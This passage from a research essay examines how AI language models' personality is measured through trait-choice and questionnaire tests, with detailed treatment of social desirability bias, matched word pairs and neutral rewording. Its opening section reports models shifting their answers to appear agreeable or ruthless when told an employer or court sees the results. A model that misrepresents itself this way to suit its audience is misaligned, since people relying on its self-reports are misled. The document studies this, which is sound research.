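| Court, good impression pays | Smaller falls, with a few scores unchanged or slightly higher | Mostly small falls, but rises in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
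| Job, bad impression pays | Higher in most models | Some rises, but many scores changed little or fell |
| Court, bad impression pays | Mixed | Some rises, but many scores changed little or fell |

Most models' psychopathy scores were close to zero at baseline, so they had little room to fall. Mistral Large 3's score started relatively high and dropped substantially in both situations that rewarded a good impression.

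The increases were modest when the prompt only hinted that a bad impression would help. Popa and colleagues then explicitly told the models to appear ruthless in the job setting or severely impaired in the court setting. In the job setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. Psychopathy also rose a lot in several models, but less consistently. The increases in the court setting were smaller but still substantial. Between 37% and 61% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing in some of these tests, probably because of safety mechanisms, but the answers it did give shifted as strongly as almost any other model's.

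So the models can produce much worse scores, and inability doesn't explain their modest response to the hints. The hints may have been ambiguous, or training may have discouraged the models from giving antisocial answers unless asked.

One weakness of the comparison with the private baseline is that the baseline prompt gives the model no role, while the treatment centre prompt makes it a candidate for work that requires empathy. A model that plays a suitable candidate will choose kinder responses even if it isn't trying to hide anything. A cleaner test would keep the job the same and change only whether the employer sees the answers.

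People generally disapprove of Machiavellianism, but most models showed more of it for the restructuring job, which seemed to call for it. They were responding to job desirability, which is how desirable a trait is in a particular role rather than in people generally. The system prompt in a trait-choice test also gives the model a role, as an AI assistant. The value *D* in the earlier choice model should therefore perhaps be a word's desirability in an assistant, which may be quite different from its desirability in a friend.

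### Trait choices in nine models

Krishna and colleagues provide evidence from trait choice itself, using the 144 words and the judge described earlier. The nine models tested were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity Mini.

The nine models, each from a different developer, produced very similar rankings. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.64 for Qwen and Trinity to 0.91 for Claude and GPT-5.1, with an average of 0.76. That is almost as high as the 0.87 average for Maiya and colleagues' three small models after all three were trained on the "loving" persona, and well above the 0.44 those models averaged before character training.

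The models' rankings were most similar for the words they favoured. The rank of a top-20 word typically varied by about 9 places between models, compared with about 16 for words near the bottom and 23 for words in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful".

A shared bias towards well-regarded words could explain some of this agreement, and models seem to rate the pleasantness of words similarly. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. Individual models' particular responses to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, but only 4.8% for valence (pleasantness), the lowest of the 14 scales. The models only rated words, though, so the study doesn't show that valence affects which traits a model adopts.

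In Krishna and colleagues' ranking, all nine models placed "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their 15 lowest traits, which fits a preference for desirable words. But models that tend to give sensible replies would also rank "foolish" low. The low rank of "sycophantic" is more informative because chatbots sometimes flatter their users, though it is as ambiguous as a low rank for "pedantic" would be.

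Social desirability has a harder time explaining the top of the ranking, which included words like "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical". A model that simply preferred the qualities most admired in a person would probably put "wise", "ethical" or "loving" first.

Job desirability explains this better, since being systematic is clearly a virtue in an assistant. Krishna and colleagues grouped 15 words as "Assistant" traits, including "factual", "practical" and "focused", and 17 as "Creative" traits, including "imaginative", "humorous" and "enthusiastic". Every model scored higher on the Assistant words. GPT-5.1 averaged 757 on the Creative words, and a word with that score would beat a neutral word only about 20% of the time. Many of the Creative words are compliments, so a preference for praise would not by itself explain why they scored so low with GPT-5.1.

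Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "conservative" rose by 61 places. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, "idealistic" by 62 places and "enthusiastic" by 47. The rise of "patient" fits either kind of desirability. But "enthusiastic" is at least as complimentary as "conservative", so the pattern looks more like a move towards what developers want from an assistant. GPT-5's unremarkable extraversion score may have a similar explanation, since people like outgoing company but don't need an assistant to be outgoing.

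The models' ordinary reply style could also explain these favourites. Chatbots often answer practical requests with headings and numbered steps, and a judge would be more likely to call such a reply "structured" than "loving", even if neither word had influenced it.

Reply style is the simpler explanation for the top words, and it could also explain much of the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Reply style is hard to separate from job desirability, because developers presumably train models to write in whatever style they think suits an assistant. But even if a model is systematic because its developers valued that quality, it could choose the word "systematic" because the word describes its replies rather than because it sounds good.

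### Comparing the rankings with desirability ratings

A next step would be to check whether a word's rank rises with its rated desirability. Krishna and colleagues don't report this, and no one seems to have published such a comparison for any trait-choice test.

The nearest equivalent is a study of questionnaires. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one main dimension, accounting for 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Three human raters judged the desirability of a sample of the statements. Across 289 statements, desirability correlated at −0.385 with how closely agreement followed this dimension. Models at the low end therefore tended to agree more with desirable statements, while those at the high end were more likely to claim feelings and bodily sensations.

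This suggests that desirability affects some models more than others, so that *w* in the choice model varies between them. But the correlation is moderate, accounting for about 15% of the differences between statements. It also concerns differences between models, so it does not show how strongly a typical model favours desirable answers.

Krishna and colleagues have published the model replies needed for a direct test, 102,560 in total from the nine models and GPT-4o. A tester would also need people to rate how desirable each of the 144 words is, once as a trait of a person and once as a trait of an AI assistant. The tester could then correlate both sets of ratings with each model's Elo scores. With 144 words, an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.44, so the test could detect a moderate relationship but not measure it precisely.

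Words like "wise" would probably get high ratings on both scales. To separate the two kinds of desirability, the tester could fit them together to the results of the individual contests:

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *w*ₚ[*D*ₚ(A) − *D*ₚ(B)] + *w*ⱼ[*D*ⱼ(A) − *D*ⱼ(B)]

Here *D*ₚ and *D*ⱼ are a word's desirability in a person and in an assistant, and *w*ₚ and *w*ⱼ are their weights. The words that people rate very differently on the two scales, perhaps "loving" or "technical", would help most in estimating the two weights separately. Agreement across the nine models would add less support than it seems, because their rankings are already so similar.

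The same replies could help to measure the effect of ordinary style. The tester could show the judge each reply with two random words that the model had not been offered, and use the judge's verdicts to build a second ranking. If "systematic" still came near the top and "foolish" near the bottom, that part of the original ranking wouldn't depend on the model having chosen between the words. The words originally offered would still influence the replies somewhat, but because they were random, their influence should mostly average out.

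Adding each word's score from this second ranking to the equation would control for much of the models' usual behaviour and for any general bias of the judge towards nice words. If *w*ₚ stayed well above zero, it would mean that offering a model a more admired trait makes it more likely to adopt that trait than its usual replies would predict. This could be because the word is flattering or because the model endorses the trait as a standard, but the ratings alone wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

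Krishna and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones. The researchers published their testing code, so others could collect the same data from current models.

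## Measuring desirability and building matched trait pairs

To correlate a model's trait ranking with desirability, a tester needs a desirability score for every word. Desirability matching needs the same scores.

### Scores from people

Norman Anderson published a widely used list of such scores for 555 trait words in 1968. *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information*, a study of Facebook profiles, repeated the procedure with 70 British undergraduates. The students rated how much they would like a person described by each word, from 0 (least favourable or desirable) to 6 (most favourable or desirable). A word's score is the average of its ratings.

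Wright (1998), in *555 Anderson personality trait words*, reproduced Anderson's full table, which runs from "sincere" at 5.73 to "liar" at 0.26. These words from it are also among the 144 in the trait-choice test:

| Score | Words |
|---|---|
| Above 4.5 | wise 5.28, humorous 5.05, imaginative 4.92, enthusiastic 4.89, respectful 4.83, patient 4.78, ethical 4.76, creative 4.62 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | agreeable 4.34, decisive 4.27, practical 4.25, casual 4.11, precise 4.00, direct 3.96, idealistic 3.84, systematic 3.66 |
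| 2.5 to 3.5 | methodical 3.25, impulsive 3.07, conservative 2.95, blunt 2.87 |
| Below 2.5 | anxious 2.46, argumentative 2.27, foolish 1.40 |

These scores support the earlier guess, based on ordinary usage, that people only mildly like a "systematic" or "methodical" person and like an "enthusiastic" person much more than a "conservative" one. Models still ranked "systematic" and "methodical" near the top in Krishna and colleagues' test. A preference for likeable traits can't explain why "enthusiastic" fell and "conservative" rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

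Anderson asked about liking, not desirability, but this probably matters little. Bellezza (1986) notes that ratings of words for pleasantness, desirability, goodness and likability are highly intercorrelated, and cites correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 between goodness and pleasantness. The age of the ratings is a bigger problem. Chandler (2018), in *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words*, had people rate Anderson's words again. The new scores correlated highly with the old ones, but the scores for a large proportion of the words had changed significantly. The 1968 scores are therefore good enough to give a rough picture of a word list, but not to match particular words closely. Anderson's list also leaves out "manipulative", "analytical", "formal" and "sycophantic".

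Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) published a newer list in *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability*. They recruited 822 native English speakers in the United States, aged 18 to 65, to rate 500 adjectives, with each person seeing 250. About half the participants rated how desirable each trait is in society, from −3 to +3, and the rest rated how positive or negative the word was for them personally, so each word has about 200 ratings of each kind. To catch careless raters, the researchers mixed in ten invented words such as "northeloomed" and excluded anyone who failed to spot at least five of them.

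The most desirable words were "trustworthy" (2.69), "hardworking" (2.56) and "helpful" (2.55), and the least desirable were "racist" (−2.70) and "violent" (−2.66). Ratings of personal feeling and of desirability in society correlated at 0.99. Only eight of the 500 words were positive on one scale and negative on the other, including "eccentric", which averaged 0.31 for personal feeling and −0.30 for desirability in society.

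*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) reprints the personal ratings for 100 of the most extreme words. "Honest" is rated 2.58 and "manipulative" −2.24, close to the invented scores of 2.5 and −2.2 in the earlier example, which paired a compliment with an insult. "Wise" is rated 2.36, "patient" 2.21 and "arrogant" −2.17.

### Scores from models

Collecting 200 human ratings per word is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models instead. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 questionnaire statements, 25 per prompt, using the question about an adult person and the 1-to-9 scale from earlier studies of people. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time. A statement's desirability score is the average of its 60 ratings.

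The two models' average ratings of the statements correlated at 0.993. The researchers also had both models rate 100 adjectives drawn at random from Britz and colleagues' list, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ratings.

Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025), in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, found the same correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o and human raters for 876 German words. GPT-4o's ratings were more extreme, with a standard deviation of 31.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27.6 for people. The researchers also tested a smaller model trained on human desirability ratings. It reached a correlation of 0.92 on words from its training data but only 0.65 on new ones. Britz and colleagues' ratings have been online since 2022, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have partly memorized them. That would make the 0.95 a less reliable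 guide to words that no one has rated, though it wouldn't make the models' scores for the rated adjectives wrong.

A correlation of 0.95 between the models' ratings and human ratings also leaves more room for error than it seems to. The human averages in Britz and colleagues' list have a standard deviation of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 9, so the typical error in predicting them would be 1.68 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.52 points, for one word. For the difference between two words, it would be about 0.74 points. People could easily rate two words that far apart even if the models rate them as equal.

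This may not be a defect. A trait-choice test needs to remove the effect of a word's desirability on the model taking the test, and another model's ratings may measure that effect better than people's do. Human ratings would then serve mainly to check that the models haven't misunderstood the question.

This argument only works if models agree with each other about which words are good. Kriegmair and Wulff provide the best evidence on that. For each of 14 properties, they divided the ratings from their ten open models into parts:

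*y* = *μ* + *τ* + *β* + *ι* + *ε*

In this model, *y* is one rating of one word by one language model, *μ* is the overall average, and *τ* is how far the word's average rating across models is above or below *μ*. The term *β* is the language model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and *ι* is how far its typical rating of this word differs from what *μ*, *τ* and *β* predict. The rest, *ε*, is noise, which the researchers could estimate because each language model rated every word five times.

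The models rated how positive each word was from 0 to 3 and, in a separate prompt, how negative it was. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other to measure valence. The share of *ι* was 4.8% for valence, as mentioned earlier, and was highest, at 34.0%, for whether a word seemed masculine or feminine.

Matching uses the difference between two words, which removes *μ* and *β* because they are the same for both. Apart from noise, what remains for a given model is:

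*y*(A) − *y*(B) = [*τ*(A) − *τ*(B)] + [*ι*(A) − *ι*(B)]

Pairing words with equal consensus scores makes the first bracket zero. Since *ι* is small for valence, the second bracket should usually be small too, so a tester can probably use one set of scores for many models.

Matched pairs should also make it easier to tell models apart. Models share a preference for words like "wise", which can make their rankings look alike, and matching removes much of this effect.

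This finding has limits. The 4.8% is a share of the variation across more than 100,000 words, ranging from very pleasant to very unpleasant. Within a matched pair, the consensus difference is close to zero, so even a small model-specific difference could determine the choice. All ten models were open models with at most 235 billion parameters. Two models can also rate a word as equally desirable but differ in *w*, the weight of desirability in their choices.

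### Desirable in an adult or in an assistant

All these ratings concern people, and a word's job desirability for an AI assistant may be different.

Anderson's raters liked "informal" (4.16) and "casual" (4.11) people, which suggests they would have rated "formal" lower. But someone who wants help with a letter to a court may prefer a formal assistant. "Deferential" is harder to predict. The closest words in Anderson's table are "submissive" (2.19), "obedient" (3.73) and "obliging" (3.89). Some people may want more deference from an assistant than from a friend, while others may worry that a deferential assistant will agree with their mistakes.

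Okada and colleagues advise researchers to collect new desirability ratings for each new language, culture or domain. *Désirabilité et utilité sociale de 308 adjectifs de personnalité et 297 professions* (Le Barbenchon, Cambon and Lavigne, 2005) is a precedent for rating the same words on more than one kind of value. It gives separate scores for social desirability and social utility, which is roughly how far a trait helps someone to succeed.

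A tester could collect job desirability ratings as follows:

- Describe the role in the same words as the trait-choice prompt, and ask how desirable each trait is in an AI assistant that is talking with a human by text. Keep the scale and its labels the same as in the ratings for an adult, so that the two sets of scores are comparable.
- Give the two questions to different groups, as Britz and colleagues did with desirability and personal feeling. Someone who has just rated "formal" for an adult may otherwise repeat the answer for an assistant, or exaggerate the difference.
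- Let raters say that they don't know a word. Many may be unsure about "credulous" or "sycophantic", and guesses would pull the averages towards the middle.
- Record who the raters are. Developers may value caution more than users do, and a single average would hide this.

Repeating the question for several kinds of work would also help, because "playful" may suit a request for a birthday poem but not one about a tax return. Maiya and colleagues' test uses real messages on many subjects, so the average rating across several kinds of work is probably closer to what the test needs than the rating for any one kind.

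The number of raters needed depends on how closely the tester wants to match traits, since matching more closely than the error in the scores achieves nothing. Leistner and colleagues had about 15 people rate each word and got a reliability of 0.98 for desirability. With scores spread as widely as theirs, that still implies an error of about 4 points out of 100 for each word and 5.5 for the difference between two words, or 0.44 on a scale from 1 to 9. With 200 raters, the error in the difference would fall to about 0.12 on the same 1-to-9 scale.

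Language models could draft the ratings with little work. Rating all 144 words 60 times, with 24 words per prompt, would take 360 short prompts for each role. Models also seem able to identify what a particular job calls for. *The use of GPT-4o and Other Large Language Models* (Bubaš, 2024) describes a study by Phillips and Robie in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than business students at faking favourable answers for a job application. But assistants may have learned their developers' view of what an assistant should be, which users may not share, so the tester should still compare a sample of the ratings with ratings from people.

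### Matching as an algorithm

With scores in hand, the obvious method is to take the two closest words, then the next two, and so on. This often leaves some badly matched words at the end. Okada and colleagues instead had a computer search over whole sets of pairs. They started with 98 of the 100 statements, having dropped two about voting, and wanted 30 pairs. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Score every statement for desirability.
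2. List all pairs whose statements measure different Big Five traits. A choice between two statements about being organised would say little about how organised the respondent is.
3. Find the set of 30 pairs whose worst-matched pair has the smallest possible gap, subject to rules that keep the questionnaire balanced.
4. Among all the sets that achieve this, choose the one with the smallest total squared gap.

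Step 3 minimises the largest value of |*D*(A) − *D*(B)| in the set, and step 4 minimises the sum of [*D*(A) − *D*(B)]². Step 3 comes first because a set with a low sum could still include one very uneven pair, in which desirability would determine the choice. Once the largest gap is as small as possible, step 4 reduces the remaining gaps overall.

The balancing rules allowed each statement to appear only once. Each trait had to appear in 12 pairs, and each of the ten possible combinations of two traits had to appear three times. Without these rules, the search could fill the questionnaire with traits that happened to have similar scores and hardly measure the others.

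The largest gap in the finished set is 0.18 and the average is 0.03. These five pairs show the range:

| Statement | Score | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all people equally | 9.00 | Complete tasks successfully | 9.00 |
| Believe that others have good intentions | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully | 7.62 |
| Keep in the background | 4.70 | Do not like poetry | 4.63 |
| Contradict others | 3.23 | Am not interested in abstract ideas | 3.17 |
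| Get back at others | 1.03 | Shirk my duties | 1.03 |

The pair about good intentions and beautiful speech is the worst match in the set. If a gap of 1 on the −3 to +3 scale shifted the log-odds by 1, as in the earlier examples with *w* = 1, this pair's gap would raise the chance of choosing the more desirable statement from 50% to only about 53%.

The researchers also required at least 40% of the pairs to combine a statement that indicates more of one trait with a statement that indicates less of another, so that the questionnaire wouldn't only compare high with high and low with low. Twelve of the 30 pairs do this, the minimum allowed, and all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits for which a low score is desirable. For instance, "Rarely lose my composure", which indicates low neuroticism, is paired with "Am skilled in handling social situations", which indicates high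 extraversion, and both are desirable. If neuroticism is replaced by its opposite, emotional stability, every pair in the questionnaire compares either the desirable ends of two traits or the undesirable ends.

The matching algorithm rarely pairs the good end of one trait with the bad end of another, because the two rarely have the same desirability.

### A small example with trait words

The same method works for single words. Take ten from the trait-choice list, with Anderson's scores and a rough grouping by trait:

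| Trait | Words |
|---|---|
| Consideration for others | respectful 4.83, patient 4.78, argumentative 2.27 |
| Imagination | imaginative 4.92, creative 4.62 |
| Planning | methodical 3.25, impulsive 3.07 |
| Candour | blunt 2.87 |
| Attachment to convention | conservative 2.95 |
| Worry | anxious 2.46 |

The closest pair in desirability from different traits is "conservative" and "blunt", only 0.08 apart. But pairing them leaves "methodical" and "impulsive" without close matches. Those two belong to the same trait, so they can't be paired with each other, and their best remaining partners are "anxious" and "argumentative", with gaps of up to 0.80.

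Matching the whole set at once avoids this. The nearest permitted partner for "methodical" is "conservative", at a distance of 0.30, so the largest gap in any complete set is at least 0.30. Step 3 therefore fixes that pair, and "impulsive" is then paired with "blunt" and "anxious" with "argumentative". The four compliments can still be paired in two ways, both within the limit. Step 4 pairs "respectful" with "imaginative" and "patient" with "creative", because the squared gaps then add up to 0.034, compared with 0.064 for the other option.

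| Pair | Scores | Gap | How the words sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| respectful or imaginative | 4.83, 4.92 | 0.09 | Both praising |
| patient or creative | 4.78, 4.62 | 0.16 | Both praising |
| methodical or conservative | 3.25, 2.95 | 0.30 | Both middling |
| impulsive or blunt | 3.07, 2.87 | 0.20 | Both middling |
| anxious or argumentative | 2.46, 2.27 | 0.19 | Both mildly blaming |

This toy version ignores the balancing rules because ten words are too few to apply them. It also shows that the rule about different traits is stricter than a trait-choice test needs. The rule makes sense for "imaginative" and "creative", which mean nearly the same thing. But "methodical" and "impulsive" are near opposites with similar scores, so a choice between them would be very informative about planning. Allowing that pair would also let us pair "conservative" with "blunt", and the largest gap in the set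 would fall from 0.30 to 0.19. Anderson's table has an even closer pair of opposites in "bold" (3.36) and "cautious" (3.34).

Pairs like these are uncommon in a test that draws its words at random. Among the 23 words in the table of Anderson's scores above, 45 of the 253 possible pairs (about 18%) have a gap of 0.30 or less. If the rest of the 144 words are similar, about 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 trials that Krishna and colleagues ran on each model used fairly well-matched words. A tester could calculate a new ranking from those trials alone and compare it with the original. This would require no new trials, but the new scores would be less precise, and words with few close matches, such as "foolish", would drop out of the ranking.

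### Where matching fails

"Methodical" and "conservative" were about equally desirable as qualities of a person in 1968, but they probably aren't as qualities of an assistant, because being methodical is useful for most tasks and being conservative isn't. A model that chose "methodical" could be responding to this difference. To prevent this, the tester can require the two traits in each pair to have similar ratings both for an adult and for an assistant, though this leaves fewer pairs to choose from.

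Ratings also bunch together at the ends of the scale. "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" both averaged 9.00 on a scale that stops at 9, so all 60 ratings of each statement were 9. Raters could not show that they thought one was better than the other. This problem could be worse with models, since GPT-4o tends to give more extreme ratings than people do. Best–worst scaling avoids the ceiling. Kriegmair and Wulff describe a large set of human valence ratings made this way, in which people saw four words at a time and picked the most and the least positive. Two excellent traits can get different scores if people pick one as the most positive more often than the other.

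Few trait words fall in the middle of the scale. Human desirability ratings form two humps, one for good traits and one for bad, in both the English and the German lists. Only four of Okada and colleagues' 30 pairs have scores between 4 and 7. This shortage is unfortunate because desirability should matter least for words in the middle.

Many words get middling scores only because raters disagree about them. In Anderson's table, "discriminating" (2.83) and "average" (2.84) have nearly the same score, but the variance of the ratings is 3.48 for "discriminating" and 0.90 for "average". Presumably some raters thought of good taste and others of prejudice. A model that takes "discriminating" in either sense will read it as a compliment or an insult, so the pair won't be matched for that model. "Conservative" may have the same problem, since it can describe someone's politics or their caution.

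Britz and colleagues suspect that few words are truly neutral, and suggest using only neutral words whose ratings have a small standard deviation, for example below 2.0. That limit is too high for matching. If ratings were spread evenly over all seven points from −3 to +3, the standard deviation would be exactly 2.0, so the rule would admit a word that raters barely agreed on. "Controlled" (mean −0.06, standard deviation 1.83) would pass. A limit of about 1.3 would exclude it but keep "cheeky" (mean −0.02, standard deviation 1.23), which is a safer choice.

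Two words can have equal average desirability ratings, with little disagreement among raters, and still differ in desirability when compared directly. People who rate "patient" and "creative" separately may call both very good, but if asked which is better, they might mostly choose the same one. A trait-choice test always presents words side by side, so separate ratings leave out part of what the model responds to.

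The remedy is to rate the pairs as well as the words. Once the algorithm has proposed pairs, the tester can ask a new group which trait in each pair is more desirable in an assistant, and keep only the pairs that split the group roughly in half. With 200 raters, the margin of error on a 50% split is about 7 percentage points. Asking models would be quicker, but the tester shouldn't discard pairs based on the answers of the model under test. If that model rates patience above creativity, the rating may reflect its actual standards, and discarding the pair would remove a difference the test was meant to find.

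None of these repairs can make "honest" and "manipulative" a matched pair. Their scores, 2.58 and −2.24, are 4.82 points apart on a scale 6 points wide. Better ratings wouldn't close the gap, because blame is part of the meaning of "manipulative". People would use a different word for someone who influenced others in a way nobody minded.

Matching can only pair "honest" and "dishonest" with traits of similar desirability. "Honest" (5.55 in Anderson's table) can be paired with "understanding" (5.49), and "dishonest" (0.41) with "cruel" (0.40). The first pair could show whether a model puts candour before sympathy, and the second which of two serious faults it would rather adopt. But choosing between "honest" and "understanding" doesn't establish how often the model misleads people. To test honesty directly against manipulation, a tester has to describe the two behaviours without using either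 word.

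## Neutral descriptions and swapped labels

Trait words usually describe and judge at the same time. *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* (Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, 2001) illustrates the difference by quoting the philosopher R. M. Hare. "This strawberry is sweet" describes a strawberry, while "This is a good strawberry" evaluates it. A tester can separate description from evaluation in a trait-choice test by finding words that describe the same conduct with different amounts of praise, or by writing descriptions that carry little praise or blame.

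### Words that cross description with praise

The psychologist Dean Peabody tried the first approach in 1967. He looked for sets of four words like this one:

| Conduct | Praising word | Blaming word |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids risks | cautious | timid |
| Takes risks | bold | rash |

Suppose a researcher describes someone as cautious and asks whether that person is more likely to be timid or bold. A respondent who relies on the description will answer "timid", but one who picks the more flattering word will answer "bold".

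Words like these also let researchers separate the two influences on a rating. Let *d* be how much a rater thinks someone avoids risks, and *e* how favourably the rater sees that person. A rating on a scale from "rash" to "cautious" reflects *d* + *e*, because its high end is both risk-averse and good. A rating on a scale from "bold" to "timid" reflects *d* − *e*. Half the sum of the two ratings gives *d*, and half the difference gives *e*.

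Peabody (1968), in *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, used 14 pairs of scales designed to separate description from evaluation. Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged their own group, each other's group, Americans and Japanese. The two groups tended to disagree in their evaluations of each other but agree about what each group was like. Saucier and colleagues report that Peabody repeatedly found two descriptive dimensions in trait inferences and in judgments of nationalities. One ran from tight ("thrifty", "stingy") to loose ("generous", "extravagant"), and the other from assertive ("bold", "rash") to unassertive ("cautious", "timid").

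Many psychologists had treated evaluation as the main part of personality judgments. In *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception*, Peabody (1970) re-examined the evidence, including results from Rosenberg and Olshan and from Felipe. He concluded that description and evaluation were about equally important in explaining which traits people think go together. In single judgments, description mattered more when the words were strongly related in what they described. De Boeck later reanalysed Peabody's scales and extracted an evaluative factor by a different procedure. In *In Search Of An Evaluative Factor*, Peabody (1978) replied that this was not the evaluative factor found in earlier research, which had clearly been the largest factor.

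Part of this disagreement is about where to draw the axes. The same ratings fit equally well whether the two axes are "cautious–rash" and "timid–bold" or description and evaluation, much as a map could use northeast and northwest instead of north and east. In *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences*, Peabody (1984) analysed 55 scales. The first factors mixed description with evaluation, and he then rotated them to separate the two.

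The 1967 study left out adjectives whose descriptive meaning Peabody couldn't separate from praise, so its findings apply to words that have both a praising and a blaming version, and "honest" may not be one of them. The study also had no words for achievement or affiliation. Peabody added those in 1984 and found three larger descriptive dimensions, though only ten undergraduates made the judgments.

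Edwards, whose early work on desirability started the argument about self-reports, got much less encouraging results when he asked people to describe themselves using sets of words such as "stingy", "thrifty", "generous" and "extravagant". *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* reports that the dimension capturing most of the variation in the answers reflected how favorable the words were, regardless of the behavior they described. People at its low end called themselves both stingy and extravagant, or both distrustful and gullible. Pettersson and colleagues have since replicated this for mood, personality and personality problems.

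A trait-choice test is closer to Edwards's task than to Peabody's, because the model chooses a trait for itself instead of inferring one trait from another. But Edwards's dimension concerns differences between people, so it doesn't show that a typical person ignores what the words describe.

The influence of praise may also depend on the topic. In *Trait Attribution* (1984), 157 British students chose two of six adjectives relating to drug use. Students with more extreme attitudes tended to ignore the description when they had to choose between a word with the right evaluation and one with the right description. If models are similar, a test with mild words could underestimate how much praise matters for honesty.

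### Rewording statements

Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, point out that it is hard to find both a positive and a negative word for the same trait. They reword whole statements instead, a method they call evaluative neutralisation. These examples come from their work on Big Five questionnaires:

| Original statement | Reworded statement |
|---|---|
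| Like order | Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order |
| Avoid contact with others | Feel at ease even with being alone |
| Love to help others | Have a need to help others |

In theory the Big Five traits are independent, but people who score high on one desirable trait tend to score high on the others, a shared tendency called a general factor. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, found that a single general factor, related to desirability, explained almost all of the overlap between traits in three questionnaires. Rewording the questionnaire statements made them much less desirable without changing the five-trait structure. People low in social desirability answered both versions similarly, while people high in it answered them more differently, as one would expect if the wording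 itself had attracted them.

The method doesn't need experts. In the 2013 study, 70 psychology students each had 15 minutes to reword ten statements. Other students rated the reworded statements for desirability, and 127 people then described themselves using some of the less desirable versions alongside original statements. The largest dimension accounted for 27.8% of the variation in the original questionnaire and 19.8% in the new one. The average correlation between traits fell from 0.27 to 0.09.

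Reliability fell with the rewording, from 0.88 to 0.70 for agreeableness and from 0.70 to 0.52 for openness. According to the study's table, the new agreeableness scale correlated at only 0.60 with the old one, though the study's text gives this figure for emotional stability. Agreeableness is the trait closest to kindness and consideration, so it may be the hardest to reword without changing it.

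Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, repeated the comparison with professionally written statements. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, students rated the originals at 6.55 on average and the reworded ones at 5.67. Adding a general factor to a statistical model of people's answers improved its fit by 0.118 for the original Swedish questionnaire, but by only 0.013 and 0.006 for the English and Swedish reworded ones, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers had set 0.02 as the smallest improvement worth counting.

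Bäckström and Björklund found a robust general factor in an ordinary questionnaire and an unreliable one after they neutralised the statements. The factor came back when they made the neutral statements evaluative again, which is the best evidence that wording causes it.

Rewording is useful only if the new statements still predict something. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* reports that the original and reworded versions predicted three sets of behaviours about equally well. People rated their own behaviour, however, so this isn't evidence about observed conduct. In the 2020 study, agreeableness correlated with life satisfaction at 0.43 in an ordinary questionnaire and 0.11 in the reworded one. Bäckström and Björklund argue that the higher figure was inflated because the ordinary questionnaire and the life satisfaction measure both invite flattering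 answers.

But the reworded statements may also measure something slightly different. A person who enjoys helping but could happily go without it should agree with "Love to help others" and disagree with "Have a need to help others". Similarly, a person can feel at ease alone without avoiding people. Most original and reworded scales correlate strongly, which suggests that much of the content survives, but the meaning of any one statement may still have changed.

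### A word set for candour and tact

For a language model, a tester could start with two ways of responding to flawed work. Suppose that a user asks for comments on a short story with a weak ending. The model could criticise the ending straight away, or it could lead up to the criticism gently. The tester can present this choice in several forms:

| Form | Candour | Tact |
|---|---|---|
| Praising label | candid | tactful |
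| Blaming label | blunt | evasive |
| Plain description | When a user's work has a fault, the assistant names the fault before any strengths | When a user's work has a fault, the assistant names the fault after two strengths |
| Invented label | "dorvic", defined by the description above | "melpic", defined by the description above |

The blaming labels are imperfect because "blunt" suggests indifference to the user's feelings and "evasive" suggests that the user may never hear about the fault. "Tactful" has the opposite problem, because it implies that the assistant softens criticism well. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor* (2020) reports that statements about how competently someone does something create a general factor of their own. A plain description should therefore leave out words like "clearly" and "skilfully", and motives such as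 "to spare the user's feelings".

The tester should also have people rate the finished descriptions, since one that sounds neutral to its writer may not sound neutral to others. Plisiecki and colleagues had raters judge questionnaire statements separately for observable behaviour, pleasantness and desirability, without seeing any model's answers, and the same method could work here. Models could screen early drafts, since the ratings Okada and colleagues collected from models closely matched human ratings.

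To check that the labels and the neutral description refer to the same behavior, the tester could show people a set of replies and ask one group which are "candid", another which are "blunt", and a third which fit the description. If the groups choose very different replies, the wordings differ in meaning as well as in how favorable they sound.

An invented label has no history of use, but "dorvic" might still sound harsher than "melpic". Swapping the two names between the definitions on half the trials would cancel that difference. The tester could also add praise or blame directly, for example by telling the model either that users find dorvic assistants refreshing or that users find them rude. The description of the conduct stays the same, but the model now has information about users' reactions. A considerate model might reasonably avoid conduct that users find rude, so a change in its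 choice wouldn't necessarily come from a preference for flattering words.

### Calculating the effects of conduct and wording

The four ordinary labels form a two-by-two design, with conduct on one side and loading on the other. The tester offers each candour word against each tact word and records how often the model chooses candour. These rates are invented:

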